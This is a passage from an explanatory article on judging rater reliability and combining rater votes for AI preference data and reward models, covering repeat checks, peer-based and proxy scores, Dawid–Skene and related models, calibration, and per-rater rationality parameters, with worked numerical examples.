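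Liu and colleagues used four preference datasets to estimate how many of each rater's comparisons an expert would have to check. The estimate was about 100 to 500 for three of the datasets, even under optimistic assumptions, and lower for the fourth because the better response was usually clear. If a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week and an expert has to check several hundred of them, the developer might as well hire the expert to do the rating.

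Repeats are a good measure of effort only if careful raters have settled preferences. The ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* made the same choice 68% of the time after three days. According to the formula, they could have guessed on 64% of the pairs, or read every pair carefully and been undecided about 64% of them. Repeats also miss consistent mistakes, so someone who always picks the longer response will get a perfect score.

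Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with at least 20 other items before each repeat so that raters don't just remember their earlier answer. That many repeats, like 20 hidden test questions, is enough to find very erratic raters but not to rank the rest. Repeats are cheap. If five raters each label 2,000 items at 50 cents a label, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to the original $5,000.

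### How consistent are raters of AI output?

Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. They wanted to know whether ratings reflect real preferences, because survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

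To find near-duplicate items, the researchers used software that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how similar two lists are. They counted a conflict when the same person's scores for two near-duplicates differed by at least 15 points. The median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of their near-duplicate pairs, and the median PluriHarms rater on 37%.

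Some raters gave nearly the same content scores at opposite ends of the scale. One PRISM rater three times saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a friendly offer of help, and scored the replies 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

The two medians probably overstate the problem. PRISM users can score several models' answers to one prompt, and those scores should differ when the answers differ in quality. The researchers examined 136 conflicting PRISM pairs and found that 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had the same response. The overall conflict rate also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers counted. In one count, 20% of 683 pairs conflicted, and in another, 55% of 43,933 did.

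The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. In four, the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and raters may have seen differences that the researcher did not. For example, the two reactor prompts had average scores of 80 and 65.

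In 44 of the PRISM conflicts, the prompt, response and model were the same. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of these to the rater having no real opinion and 14 to the rater forming one on the spot. For example, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive. They attributed four more to confusion or careless reading, and one to a real but unsettled preference. These explanations are the researchers' interpretations, based partly on whether they thought anyone could have a stable preference about the content.

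To see whether inconsistency affects judgments of harm, they used a different measure. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, then calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the rater's scores

A ratio of 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most raters had an average ratio below 1. The less consistent half of the raters judged content 13 points less harmful, on average, than the other half did.

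The researchers then simulated panels of five raters, counting a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But in their detailed results, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%) changed when only the more consistent half of the raters could serve, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half could. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two.

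This ratio may penalise good judgment. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts ranging from clearly harmless to clearly dangerous, so a careful rater should give different scores to prompts on the same theme. A rater who gave every self-harm prompt the same score, whether it asked for help or for a method, would have a perfect ratio of 0 on that theme. The 13-point gap therefore doesn't show that lenient raters are less reliable, nor do the flipped verdicts show which panel was right.

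Age, education, politics and psychological traits barely predicted which raters would be inconsistent, so a developer can't screen for inconsistency with a questionnaire. The ratio also varied more between themes than between people, which suggests that rewriting confusing questions might help more than removing raters. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency improves the reward model.

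### Comparing a rater with the group

Peer-based scores measure how close a rater's answers are to other people's. The simplest is the share of questions on which the rater agrees with another rater, averaged over all the other raters. *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (2019) tested this on cancer diagnoses, political forecasts and general knowledge, and found that people who agreed more with others were usually more accurate. Atanasov and Himmelstein report rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.84 between agreement and accuracy in this research, though both were measured on the same questions.

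The reason is easiest to see with two-way questions. If a rater has accuracy p, the others have accuracy q, and everyone errs independently, the chance that the rater agrees with another person is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

When the other raters are right 70% of the time, a rater with 90% accuracy agrees with them on 66% of questions, and a rater with 60% accuracy agrees on 54%. When the others are right only 40% of the time, which is close to ordinary people's accuracy on the newer AI-generated faces, the better rater agrees with them less often than the worse one does, on 42% of questions compared with 48%.

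A proxy score does the same for probabilities. It is a Brier score with the group's estimate in place of the outcome:

proxy score = 2 × (rater's probability − group's probability)²

Suppose forecasters give an average chance of 70% that a central bank will cut its interest rate. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) push such averages towards 0 or 1, as the Good Judgment Project did, and their formula turns 70% into 84%. Each forecast is then compared with this adjusted average to give a proxy score, where lower is better. Someone who said 80% gets 0.004 and someone who said 40% gets 0.40, so the first forecaster has the better score before anyone knows what the bank will do. If the bank cuts its rate, their Brier scores will be 0.08 and 0.72. If it doesn't, they will be 1.28 and 0.32, and the proxy score will have favoured the less accurate forecaster.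 A developer could score raters in the same way by asking them how likely it is that response A is better than response B.

Proxy scores work if the group's estimates are right on average, because random errors then add the same expected penalty to everyone's score. But if the group is biased, people who share its bias score best. Suppose the group gives an 80% chance to events that really have a 50% chance. Someone who correctly says 50% gets a penalty of 0.18 each time, while someone who repeats the group's mistake gets none.

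Witkowski and colleagues tested the method on the Good Judgment Project's forecasts. For 210 pairs of forecasters who had answered at least 60 of the same questions, they tried to identify the better one from up to 30 questions. With 30 questions, they estimate that they picked the better forecaster 73% of the time using proxy scores and 82% using scores based on real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores worked slightly better, probably because a single outcome involves more luck than the average of many forecasts.

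In Atanasov and Himmelstein's analysis, proxy scores on half of a person's questions correlated at 0.60 with accuracy on the other half, compared with 0.74 for past accuracy. The correlation for proxy scores was still 0.52 when only the first forecast on each question was counted. Atanasov and Himmelstein also describe a smaller study in which peer-based scores were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than at identifying the strongest.

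These results may overstate how well such scoring would work for rating AI output. The forecasters regularly saw how accurate they had been, which would tend to correct a shared bias, but raters seldom get such feedback. Paying raters for agreement could also change their behaviour, because they would all get perfect scores if everyone always chose the first response. Witkowski and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether people exploit such schemes in practice.

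### Asking raters to predict other people's answers

Two methods associated with the psychologist Drazen Prelec try to avoid simply rewarding the majority. In the Bayesian truth serum, which he proposed in 2004, raters give their own answer and predict what share of the others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

log(actual share / predicted share)

and raters earn a separate score for accurate predictions. Suppose 30% of raters call a joke offensive, when all of them had predicted 20%. Those who called it offensive score log(0.30/0.20) = 0.41. The rest score log(0.70/0.80) = −0.13, even though they are the majority.

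The method is designed to reward honest answers. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people do. Someone who finds the joke offensive should therefore expect that answer to be more common than the group predicts, which gives them a reason to choose it. But honest answers can still be wrong, and if many raters misread a question in a way that nobody foresaw, their mistaken answer will be more common than predicted and will score well. The original method also suits large groups whose members start from similar beliefs, though Atanasov and Himmelstein mention a later version for small groups that doesn't assume similar beliefs.

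The "surprisingly popular" rule uses the same two questions to choose an answer, selecting the one that is more common than people predicted. A developer could then score the raters against that answer. Suppose one response says that Australia's capital is Sydney and another says Canberra. Of 100 raters, 60 choose Sydney and expect 10% of people to choose Canberra. The other 40 know that it is Canberra but expect only 30% to choose it, because they know that many people get this wrong. The average prediction for Canberra is 18% and the actual share is 40%, so the rule correctly selects Canberra.

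The rule depends on better-informed raters knowing that others are likely to be wrong. If the 40 had expected 90% of people to choose Canberra, the average prediction would have been 42%. Canberra would then have been less popular than predicted, and the rule would have selected Sydney.

The rule may not help with AI judges. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) study a version that infers the models' predictions from how their answers usually go together, instead of asking for them. They prove that, on average, this version separates the right answer from the wrong ones no better than a majority vote does. They attribute this to models having less of the systematic bias that the rule exploits in people. Human raters can have such biases, but asking them to predict other people's answers adds a second question to every item.

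### When the crowd outvotes the expert

The main objection to peer-based scores is that they reward errors most raters share and penalise the rare expert who is right when most others are wrong. The Dawid–Skene model, which estimates the true labels and each rater's error rates together, can have the same problem because it also relies on patterns of agreement.

Suppose a large panel compares 100 pairs of responses. In 80 of them, the better response is fairly easy to see. In the other 20, the worse response is fluent but contains an error that most people miss. Ordinary raters are right on 80% of the easy pairs and 20% of the misleading ones, while an expert is right on 90% of both. The panel's majority vote will be right on almost all the easy pairs and wrong on almost all the misleading ones.

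| Out of 100 pairs | Ordinary rater | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 68 | 90 |
| Choices that match the majority | 80 | 74 |

The ordinary rater makes more than three times as many errors as the expert but gets a better peer-based score. A developer who required 77% agreement with the majority would keep the ordinary raters and dismiss the expert. With these accuracies, the expert scores lower only when misleading pairs make up more than an eighth of the total, which helps explain why peer-based scores can work well on ordinary questions.

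A larger panel would only repeat the crowd's mistakes, but a developer can reduce the risk by having a specialist check some of each rater's disagreements with the majority. In the example, the expert is right on 18 of the 26 pairs where they disagree with the majority, while an ordinary rater is right on 4 of 20. If a specialist checked ten of each person's disagreements, the expert would be right on about seven and the ordinary rater on two. That difference is much larger than the difference in their agreement scores, and finding it takes far fewer checks than Liu and colleagues estimated for preferences. But this method works only where the specialist can establish the right answer. The specialist should also check some pairs on which nearly everyone agrees, because most of the crowd's shared mistakes are there.

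Raters can also give written reasons, which other people can check. If one rater says that a program fails when its input is empty, a colleague can test that by running the program, even if the colleague would never have spotted the bug. How the reasons are written is a weaker clue to accuracy. In two studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein cite, forecasters who wrote longer explanations were slightly more accurate, with correlations of 0.12 and 0.22. Comparing the event with similar past cases was somewhat more strongly correlated with accuracy, at 0.18 and 0.32. A chatbot can now write long explanations that include such comparisons, so developers should check the reasons rather than reward their style.

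Some questions eventually get an answer. A forecast comes true or doesn't, and a later test may confirm a diagnosis that most raters rejected. The developer can then replace the peer-based score with an accuracy score and restore a dissenter who turned out to be right, but only if it kept each rater's original answer and continued to collect the dissenter's ratings in the meantime.

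## How should raters' votes be combined?

The simplest way to combine several ratings into one answer is a majority vote, which counts a rater who makes one mistake in ten the same as a rater who makes three in ten. Giving better raters more weight can improve the result if the developer knows roughly who they are and the raters don't all make the same mistakes.

### Weights when accuracy is known

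Suppose a rater compares responses A and B, and either is equally likely to be better. A rater with accuracy p votes for A with probability p if A is better, and with probability 1 − p if B is. By Bayes' rule, a vote for A therefore multiplies the odds that A is better by p/(1 − p), and a vote for B divides them by the same amount. A 90% rater's vote changes the odds by a factor of 9, and a 70% rater's by 2.33. If the raters make mistakes independently, the developer can multiply these factors together or, more conveniently, add their logarithms:

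log(odds that A is better) = total of log(p/(1 − p)) for votes for A − the same total for votes for B

The developer chooses A if the result is above zero. A vote from a rater who is right with probability p has a log-odds weight of log(p/(1 − p)). This is 2.20 for a 90% rater, 0.85 for a 70% rater and zero for someone who guesses. A rater who is right 42% of the time, as ordinary people were with the newer AI-generated faces, gets −0.32, so their vote for A counts slightly in favour of B.

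Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published the rule in 1982, according to *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026). Ai and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the votes is right more often, if the raters' errors are independent.

If one rater is 90% accurate and two are 70% accurate, a majority vote is right 86.8% of the time, which is worse than the best rater alone. The majority is right if the best rater and at least one other are right (0.9 × 0.91 = 81.9%), or if the best rater is wrong and both others are right (0.1 × 0.49 = 4.9%). Under log-odds weights, the two weaker raters have a combined weight of 1.69, less than the best rater's 2.20, so the group always follows the best rater and is right 90% of the time.

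| Group | Equal votes | Log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|
| One rater at 90%, two at 70% | 86.8% | 90.0% |
| One rater at 90%, four at 70% | 89.0% | 91.7% |
| One rater at 90%, six at 70% | 91.1% | 93.2% |

The weighted vote overrules the best rater only when all four weaker raters disagree with that rater. If the weights were the accuracies themselves, the result would always match a simple majority, because three 70% raters would have 2.1 votes against 1.6 for the best rater and the remaining weaker one.

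When there are K possible answers and all wrong answers are equally likely, the weight for a rater with accuracy p becomes log((K − 1)p/(1 − p)). With four options, two raters with 70% accuracy who agree outweigh one with 90% accuracy, by 3.89 to 3.30, because two people who were both wrong would probably have picked different answers. This advantage would be much smaller if one wrong answer were especially tempting.

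A single accuracy figure can also fail to show how much evidence a vote provides. The two red-team raters described earlier were each right 70% of the time, but one flagged responses more readily than the other. A flag from the readier rater doubles the odds of harm (0.8/0.4), while a flag from the more reluctant one triples them (0.6/0.2). If both flag a response, the odds rise sixfold. But if only one response in ten is harmful, the odds start at 1 to 9, and two flags raise the probability of harm only to 40%.

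### Estimating accuracy from the votes

Developers often don't know how accurate their raters are. The Dawid–Skene model, which two statisticians published in 1979 for combining doctors' diagnoses, gets round this in four steps:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Use these answers to draw up an error table for each rater, showing how often they give each label when each answer is the true one.
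3. Use the error tables and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each answer for every item.
4. Draw up new error tables from these probabilities, and repeat until the numbers settle.

Suppose raters A, B and C each judge the same 100 red-team responses, and the majority calls 40 of them harmful. If we take those verdicts as correct for now, A flagged 38 of the 40 harmful responses (95%) and 3 of the 60 harmless ones (5%). B and C each flagged 28 of the harmful ones (70%) and 6 of the harmless ones (10%).

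Suppose only A flagged a response. The probability that the response is harmful and would get these three votes is 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0342. The probability that it is harmless and would get them is 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0243. The response is therefore harmful with probability 0.0342/(0.0342 + 0.0243), or 58%, although the majority called it harmless.

| Who flagged it | Number of responses | Majority verdict | Probability of harm after one round |
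|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 14 | Harmful | 99.8% |
| A and one other | 24 | Harmful | 97% |
| B and C | 2 | Harmful | 63% |
| Only A | 3 | Harmless | 58% |
| Only B or only C | 12 | Harmless | 8% |
| Nobody | 45 | Harmless | 0.4% |

A can outvote B and C when only A flags a response, but not when both of them flag one and A doesn't, because B and C often miss harmful responses and seldom flag harmless ones. When the developer recalculates the error tables, A's false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 3.5%, and the probability that a response flagged only by A is harmful rises to 73%.

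A had this influence because A disagreed with the majority on only 5 responses, compared with 18 each for B and C. If B and C had both copied the same chatbot, their votes would always have matched the majority. The model would then have estimated their accuracy as perfect and given A's votes no weight.

The votes alone also aren't enough to determine whether most raters are right. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for a related method, the model would fit the same votes equally well if every answer and every rater's ability were reversed. Starting from the majority vote favours the version in which the majority is usually right.

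### Difficult items and careless raters

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that a rater is equally likely to make a given mistake on every item with the same true answer. GLAD, short for "Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties", adds a measure of how easy each item is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability × ease))

In GLAD, a rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when an item's ease is 1, but only 62% when it is 0.25. Difficult items therefore affect estimates of ability less, and a rater who gets many of them is penalised less heavily. On a yes-or-no question, once the abilities are known, difficulty shrinks every rater's weight by the same proportion, which makes the result less certain but doesn't change which answer wins. Ease is always positive, so GLAD can't represent a misleading item on which good raters do worse than chance.

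MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) allows for raters who don't always read the item. It assumes that on each item a rater either gives the true answer or answers carelessly, following a personal habit such as usually clicking "harmless". Suppose a rater is careless 40% of the time and clicks "harmless" in 90% of those cases. They would flag 64% of harmful responses and 4% of harmless ones, so their flag multiplies the odds that a response is harmful by 16. Their "harmless" verdict divides those odds by only 2.7, because it could easily be a careless click.

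### Using known answers to anchor the estimates

If the developer has trusted answers to some items, it can keep those fixed in every round while the model estimates the rest. In the earlier example, suppose the three raters also judged 20 responses known to be harmless, and A flagged eight of them while B and C flagged two each. A's false-alarm rate would rise to 11 in 80, or 14%. The probability of harm for a response that only A flagged would fall from 58% to 34%, so the response would be classed as harmless, in line with the majority vote.

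Items with known answers are most useful when most raters may make the same mistake, or when one kind of answer is too rare for the votes alone to give a good estimate of how often each rater misses it. These items should resemble the ordinary work, as in a qualifying test.

Some projects use known answers only to catch poor work. Zverev, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) had Mechanical Turk workers label the sights and sounds in short video clips for a benchmark called VGGSounder. Each batch of 20 clips included two that experts had already labelled. The researchers rejected batches with very low scores on those two clips, then combined the remaining labels using the Dawid–Skene model.

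### How much do these methods improve accuracy?

On real data, more complex methods are on average only slightly more accurate than majority voting. *Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) compared ten existing methods and a new one on 19 datasets, most with about five or more labels per item. Majority voting averaged 82.0% accuracy, Dawid–Skene and GLAD both averaged 83.1%, and the best methods averaged 83.5%. GLAD beat majority voting consistently enough for the difference to be statistically significant, but Dawid–Skene did not. Dawid–Skene worked well when raters found some categories much harder than others, but did worse when there were too few labels to fill in its error tables.

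Wullschleger and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets with trusted answers. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines the share of each category's members that a method finds with the share of its choices for that category that are right.

| Task | Labels per item | Majority | Dawid–Skene | GLAD | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music genres | 4 | 69.4 | 77.1 | 78.8 | 79.8 |
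| Look-alike animals | 5 | 81.2 | 84.3 | 82.4 | 82.3 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 6 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 10 | 91.7 | 92.9 | 92.6 | 92.2 |
| Simple photographs, many labels | 51 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| Simple photographs, few labels | 3 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.1 |

The gain was largest for music, where the workers' accuracy varied most, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. Dawid–Skene gained less than the other two methods there. With ten genres, it must estimate a table of 90 separate error rates for each worker, but the average worker had labelled only 67 clips. The full table helped with the animals, where people confused particular pairs of species.

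Majority voting left little room for improvement on the photographs with 51 labels each, and the gains on the sentence task were small enough to be due to chance. These results fit the claim in *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), citing earlier studies, that simple majorities do better than these models when there are 10 to 20 fairly good annotators.

The models are more useful when some raters are very poor. Wullschleger and colleagues replaced the labels of up to half the people in the animal dataset with random ones, and the models' lead over majority voting grew. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives a similar theoretical example with a few experts among many people who answer at random. Dawid–Skene can identify the experts, whose answers have little effect on a majority vote.

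The same paper also has an example in which majority voting does better than Dawid–Skene because some raters are experts on only one type of item. Dawid–Skene gives these raters a large weight even on items they know nothing about. A programmer who is excellent at judging code could gain too much influence over medical answers. The developer can fit the model separately for each subject, though this leaves fewer labels for each estimate. *Recovering Labels from Crowdsourced Data* studies a more flexible model that lets a rater's ability vary between tasks.

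Dawid–Skene can also either reduce or increase error when labels are graded. In *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing* (2015), it reduced the average squared error on web search results from 0.93 to 0.54, but increased it on a dataset of ages from 0.73 to 0.85. The model treats neighbouring grades as unrelated categories, so it ignores how close a wrong answer was.

Better labels don't always produce a much better model. Wullschleger and colleagues trained classifiers on the combined labels and found that using Dawid–Skene instead of majority voting raised F1 by 4 points for music, 2 for animals and less than 1 for film reviews. It lowered the score slightly on the other three datasets. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports that Dawid–Skene labels improved one type of classifier by 1.2 to 1.8 points and a simpler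 type by less than 1. That experiment used votes from 12 simulated annotators, so the gains depend on how realistic the simulated mistakes were.

A newer approach is to train one model and use it on many datasets, rather than fit a separate model to each. *Towards a Foundation Model for Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes CrowdFM, a model trained on a large collection of artificial votes. On 22 real datasets, CrowdFM matched or beat methods fitted to each dataset separately. This may help small projects, which have too little data to estimate each rater's errors well.

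### How sure is the combined answer?

A developer may want to know how likely a combined answer is to be right, for example to send doubtful cases to a specialist. The winning answer's share of the votes is a poor estimate of this. If nine independent raters with 80% accuracy split 6 to 3, the winning answer has 67% of the votes but a 98% chance of being right, because each of its three extra votes multiplies the odds by 4.

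In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) found that majority vote shares were underconfident across 39 datasets labelled by people, while Dawid–Skene and GLAD were overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 12 percentage points for majority voting, about 14 for each of the two models, and 12.5 for CrowdFM, which was also overconfident.

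The researchers then used items with known answers to rescale the probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, this means dividing the log-odds by a number T. If T is 2, a probability of 99% becomes 91%. Rescaling doesn't change which answer wins, but it reduced the average gap to 5.9 points for Dawid–Skene and 4.3 for CrowdFM, though only to 10.6 for majority voting. It made the probabilities less extreme, whereas the Good Judgment Project pushed them towards 0 or 1. Raters who read the same response and fall for the same error add less evidence than the same number of independent raters would.

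### The case for equal votes

Weighting votes can reduce accuracy when a developer estimates the weights from too few items. Suppose three raters all have 80% accuracy, so a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. A developer who doesn't know this gives each rater ten test questions, and they happen to get 10, 8 and 7 right. To avoid treating 10 out of 10 as perfection, the developer adds one imaginary right answer and one wrong one to each score, which gives log-odds weights of 2.40, 1.10 and 0.69. Even with this adjustment, the first rater outvotes the other two together, and the group's accuracy falls to 80%.

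In about 39% of such groups, one rater would get this much power by luck. On average, weighting would lower accuracy from 89.6% to about 86%. If each rater answered 100 test questions, one rater would almost never get this much power by luck. Moving each score towards the group average, as with qualifying tests, also reduces the risk.

When raters do differ, rough estimates of their accuracy can be good enough. In the group with one 90% rater and four 70% raters, the developer would get the best possible result with any estimate of the top rater's accuracy from 85% to 96%. If three raters have accuracies of 75%, 80% and 85%, exact log-odds weights always give the same answer as a simple majority, because any two raters outweigh the third.

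*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) simulated six AI judges that made independent errors. Weights estimated without an answer key helped when the judges' quality was uneven, but added little when they were all strong.

Shared errors are harder to deal with. Suppose five raters each have 80% accuracy. If they err independently, their majority vote is right 94.2% of the time. But suppose a tenth of the items contain a fluent but false claim that fools all five, and the raters err independently on the rest. Each rater is still right 80% of the time overall, but the majority is right only 89.0% of the time, and adding more raters of the same kind could never raise this above 90%. When all five agree in this second case, the log-odds formula gives a 99.9% chance that they are right, but the true chance is 83%.

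For average scores, a common formula shows how much correlation reduces the value of extra raters. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of r, then n raters are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, ten raters are worth 2.7, and no number of raters is worth more than 3.3. A developer may therefore gain more from a rater with a different background than from another copy of the best one, much as a forecaster with different information can improve a group's average.

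### Choosing a small group and giving everyone an equal vote

A developer can use its estimates of skill to choose the best raters, then count their votes equally. In *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick (2014) call such a group a "select crowd". They ranked people by a sign of ability, such as accuracy on recent questions, and averaged the judgments of the top five. These averages were accurate across a wide range of conditions in simulations and 90 existing datasets. Averaging five people is safer than relying on the single best person when past results are a poor guide to skill, and safer than averaging everybody when many of them know little.

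The evidence comes from numerical judgments, but the same reasoning applies to votes. Suppose five raters have 85% accuracy, six have 60%, and all err independently.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal votes for all 11 | 94.5% |
| Equal votes for the best five | 97.3% |
| Log-odds weights for all 11 | 97.4% |

Using only the best five raters achieves nearly all the benefit of full weighting. The developer only needs to know who belongs in the top group, and it doesn't have to pay for six more sets of ratings that barely affect the result. If the test put one or two people in the wrong group, the chosen five would do worse, but the loss would be smaller than if the developer had relied on a single rater.

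### Cooke's weights for experts

Engineers and risk analysts have debated for decades whether weighting experts by their performance is worth the trouble. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's method, experts estimate unknown quantities, such as how often a type of valve fails. For each, they give a middle estimate and a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. They do the same for "seed" questions, often about ten, whose answers the analyst knows.

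An expert's weight depends on two scores:

weight = statistical accuracy × informativeness

Statistical accuracy measures how well the seed answers fit the expert's ranges. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of the answers should lie below the range, 45% between its lower end and the middle estimate, 45% between the middle estimate and the upper end, and 5% above it. The score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by chance, depart from these proportions at least as much as this expert did. Informativeness is higher when the ranges are narrower. Experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight.

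The resulting weights can be extremely uneven. Suppose an expert gives ranges for ten seed questions, and one answer falls below its range, four fall in the lower half, four in the upper half and one above. That expert's statistical accuracy is about 0.83. A second expert's ranges are too narrow, so three answers fall below, two in each half and three above, giving a statistical accuracy of about 0.002. Even if the second expert's informativeness were twice as high, the first would get more than 200 times as much weight.

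Early comparisons used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the results, which favours performance weighting. Robert Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method*, re-examined 14 studies by leaving out one seed question at a time, setting the weights from the rest and testing the combined estimate on the missing question. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine studies, which would happen at least 21% of the time if the methods were equally good. Cooke objected that the test was biased. Leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in the estimate tested on that question.

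In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, down from 32 when the same questions were used to set and test the weights. A result of 26 or more would be very unlikely if neither method had an advantage.

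But performance weighting did better on only one of the score's two parts. On the held-out questions, its estimates were about twice as informative as those from equal weights, while its statistical accuracy was about 75% as high. Whether that is better depends on how much the user values narrow ranges. Someone choosing between designs may need them, but someone who wants to avoid overconfidence may prefer equal weights. Raters who choose between two responses don't give ranges, so the weighting methods can be compared only on how often the combined answer is right.

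### When to select, weight or average

Choosing the best raters makes most sense before the work begins, when there are many applicants and a test of reasonable length shows large differences between them. If the remaining raters have similar accuracy, equal votes are sensible. Equal votes are also safer when the developer has only ten or twenty items with known answers for each rater.

Weighting is more useful once a developer has labels from raters of uneven skill and can't collect better ones. It can also help when hundreds of raters work on a project but only three or four see each item, since one item may get three strong raters and another may get one strong rater and two weak ones. Each rater needs a long enough record in the same subject for the weight to be reliable. If the same raters stay on the project, the developer can fit a Dawid–Skene model once and use it to weight their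 later votes, as *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) describes.

These methods assume that there is one right answer. If raters have their own standards, a Dawid–Skene model may treat people with an unusual but legitimate view as inaccurate and reduce their influence. Chew and colleagues offer a statistical check on the assumption.

A developer can compare voting methods on its own data without building a large answer key, because it only needs to check the items on which the methods disagree. Suppose equal votes and weighted votes give different answers on 50 of 1,000 comparisons. A specialist checks those 50 without knowing which method chose which answer, and finds that the weighted vote is right on 35 and the equal vote on 15. Weighting therefore gets 20 more comparisons right, a gain of 2 percentage points. If the split were 27 to 23, the difference could easily be luck, and the developer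 might as well keep the simple majority.

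## How can a reward model take account of rater skill?

A reward model can allow for rater skill even when only one person has judged each pair, because it learns from all the comparisons at once. Voting methods need several raters per item, since they choose one label for each item before training begins.

### A separate β for each rater

A developer can extend the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts choices from the gap between two responses' rewards, by giving each rater k a rationality parameter, written β:

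P(rater k prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−β_k(r(A) − r(B)))

A rater with a β of 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high β almost always picks the response with the higher reward. If response A's reward is 1 point higher than B's, a rater with a β of 2 chooses A 88% of the time, and one with a β of 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time.

Under this formula, mistakes become rare once the gap is large. But a rater who doesn't always read the responses also makes mistakes on obvious pairs, as the last column of the table shows.

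| Gap in reward | β = 2 | β = 0.5 | β = 2, but guesses on a fifth of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 56% | 68% |
| 1 | 88% | 62% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 82% | 90% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 95% | 90% |

A reward model can use a low β for a rater who can't see small differences in quality, and a fixed share of guesses or errors for a rater who is careless.

### What happens if the developer treats raters alike

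Suppose the raters with βs of 2 and 0.5 judge the same pairs equally often, and the developer gives both a β of 1. When the true gap is 1, they choose the better response 75% of the time on average, and the model learns a gap of 1.11. When the true gap is 3, they choose it 91% of the time, and the model learns a gap of 2.28. The second gap is three times the first, but the model learns that it is only about twice as large. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that no single β can represent such a mixed group.

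If the raters judge different pairs, the model can even get the ranking wrong. Suppose A is 1 point better than B, and C is 2 points better than B. The stronger rater compares A with B many times and chooses A 88% of the time, so the model learns a gap of 2. The weaker rater compares C with B and chooses C 73% of the time, so the model learns a gap of 1 and scores A above C, although C is better. With the correct β for each rater, the model would learn the true gaps from the same choices.

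### Fixing the scale

The formula multiplies β by the gap in reward, so doubling every reward and halving every β leaves all the predictions unchanged. The data alone therefore can't show whether the raters are skilled or the responses are far apart in reward. The developer has to fix the scale, for example by setting one rater's β to 1 or by setting the reward gap between two reference responses. This choice affects later training because, if the rewards double and the penalty for departing from the language model's earlier behaviour stays the same, the penalty has half as much influence relative to the rewards.

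The ratio between two raters' βs doesn't depend on the anchor. If both judge the same pair many times, then for each of them

log(P / (1 − P)) = β × gap

The log-odds of being right are 2 for the rater who is right 88% of the time and 0.5 for the one who is right 62% of the time, so the first rater's β is four times the second's, whatever the gap is.

Freedman and colleagues tested this approach on simulated raters with βs of 0.01 and 1. The mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. An error of that size is small enough to distinguish a competent rater from one who is guessing, but too large to rank two competent raters.

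### Raters with specialities

One β per rater is still too simple if a programmer judges code well and medical answers badly. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let β depend on the pair being compared as well as the rater. They simulated four raters, each most reliable in one area and less reliable further from it. The raters compared the movements of simulated machines that the PEBBLE algorithm was training to walk or to balance a pole on a cart.

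The researchers varied who judged each pair and which pairs they judged. The table gives the average final reward over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

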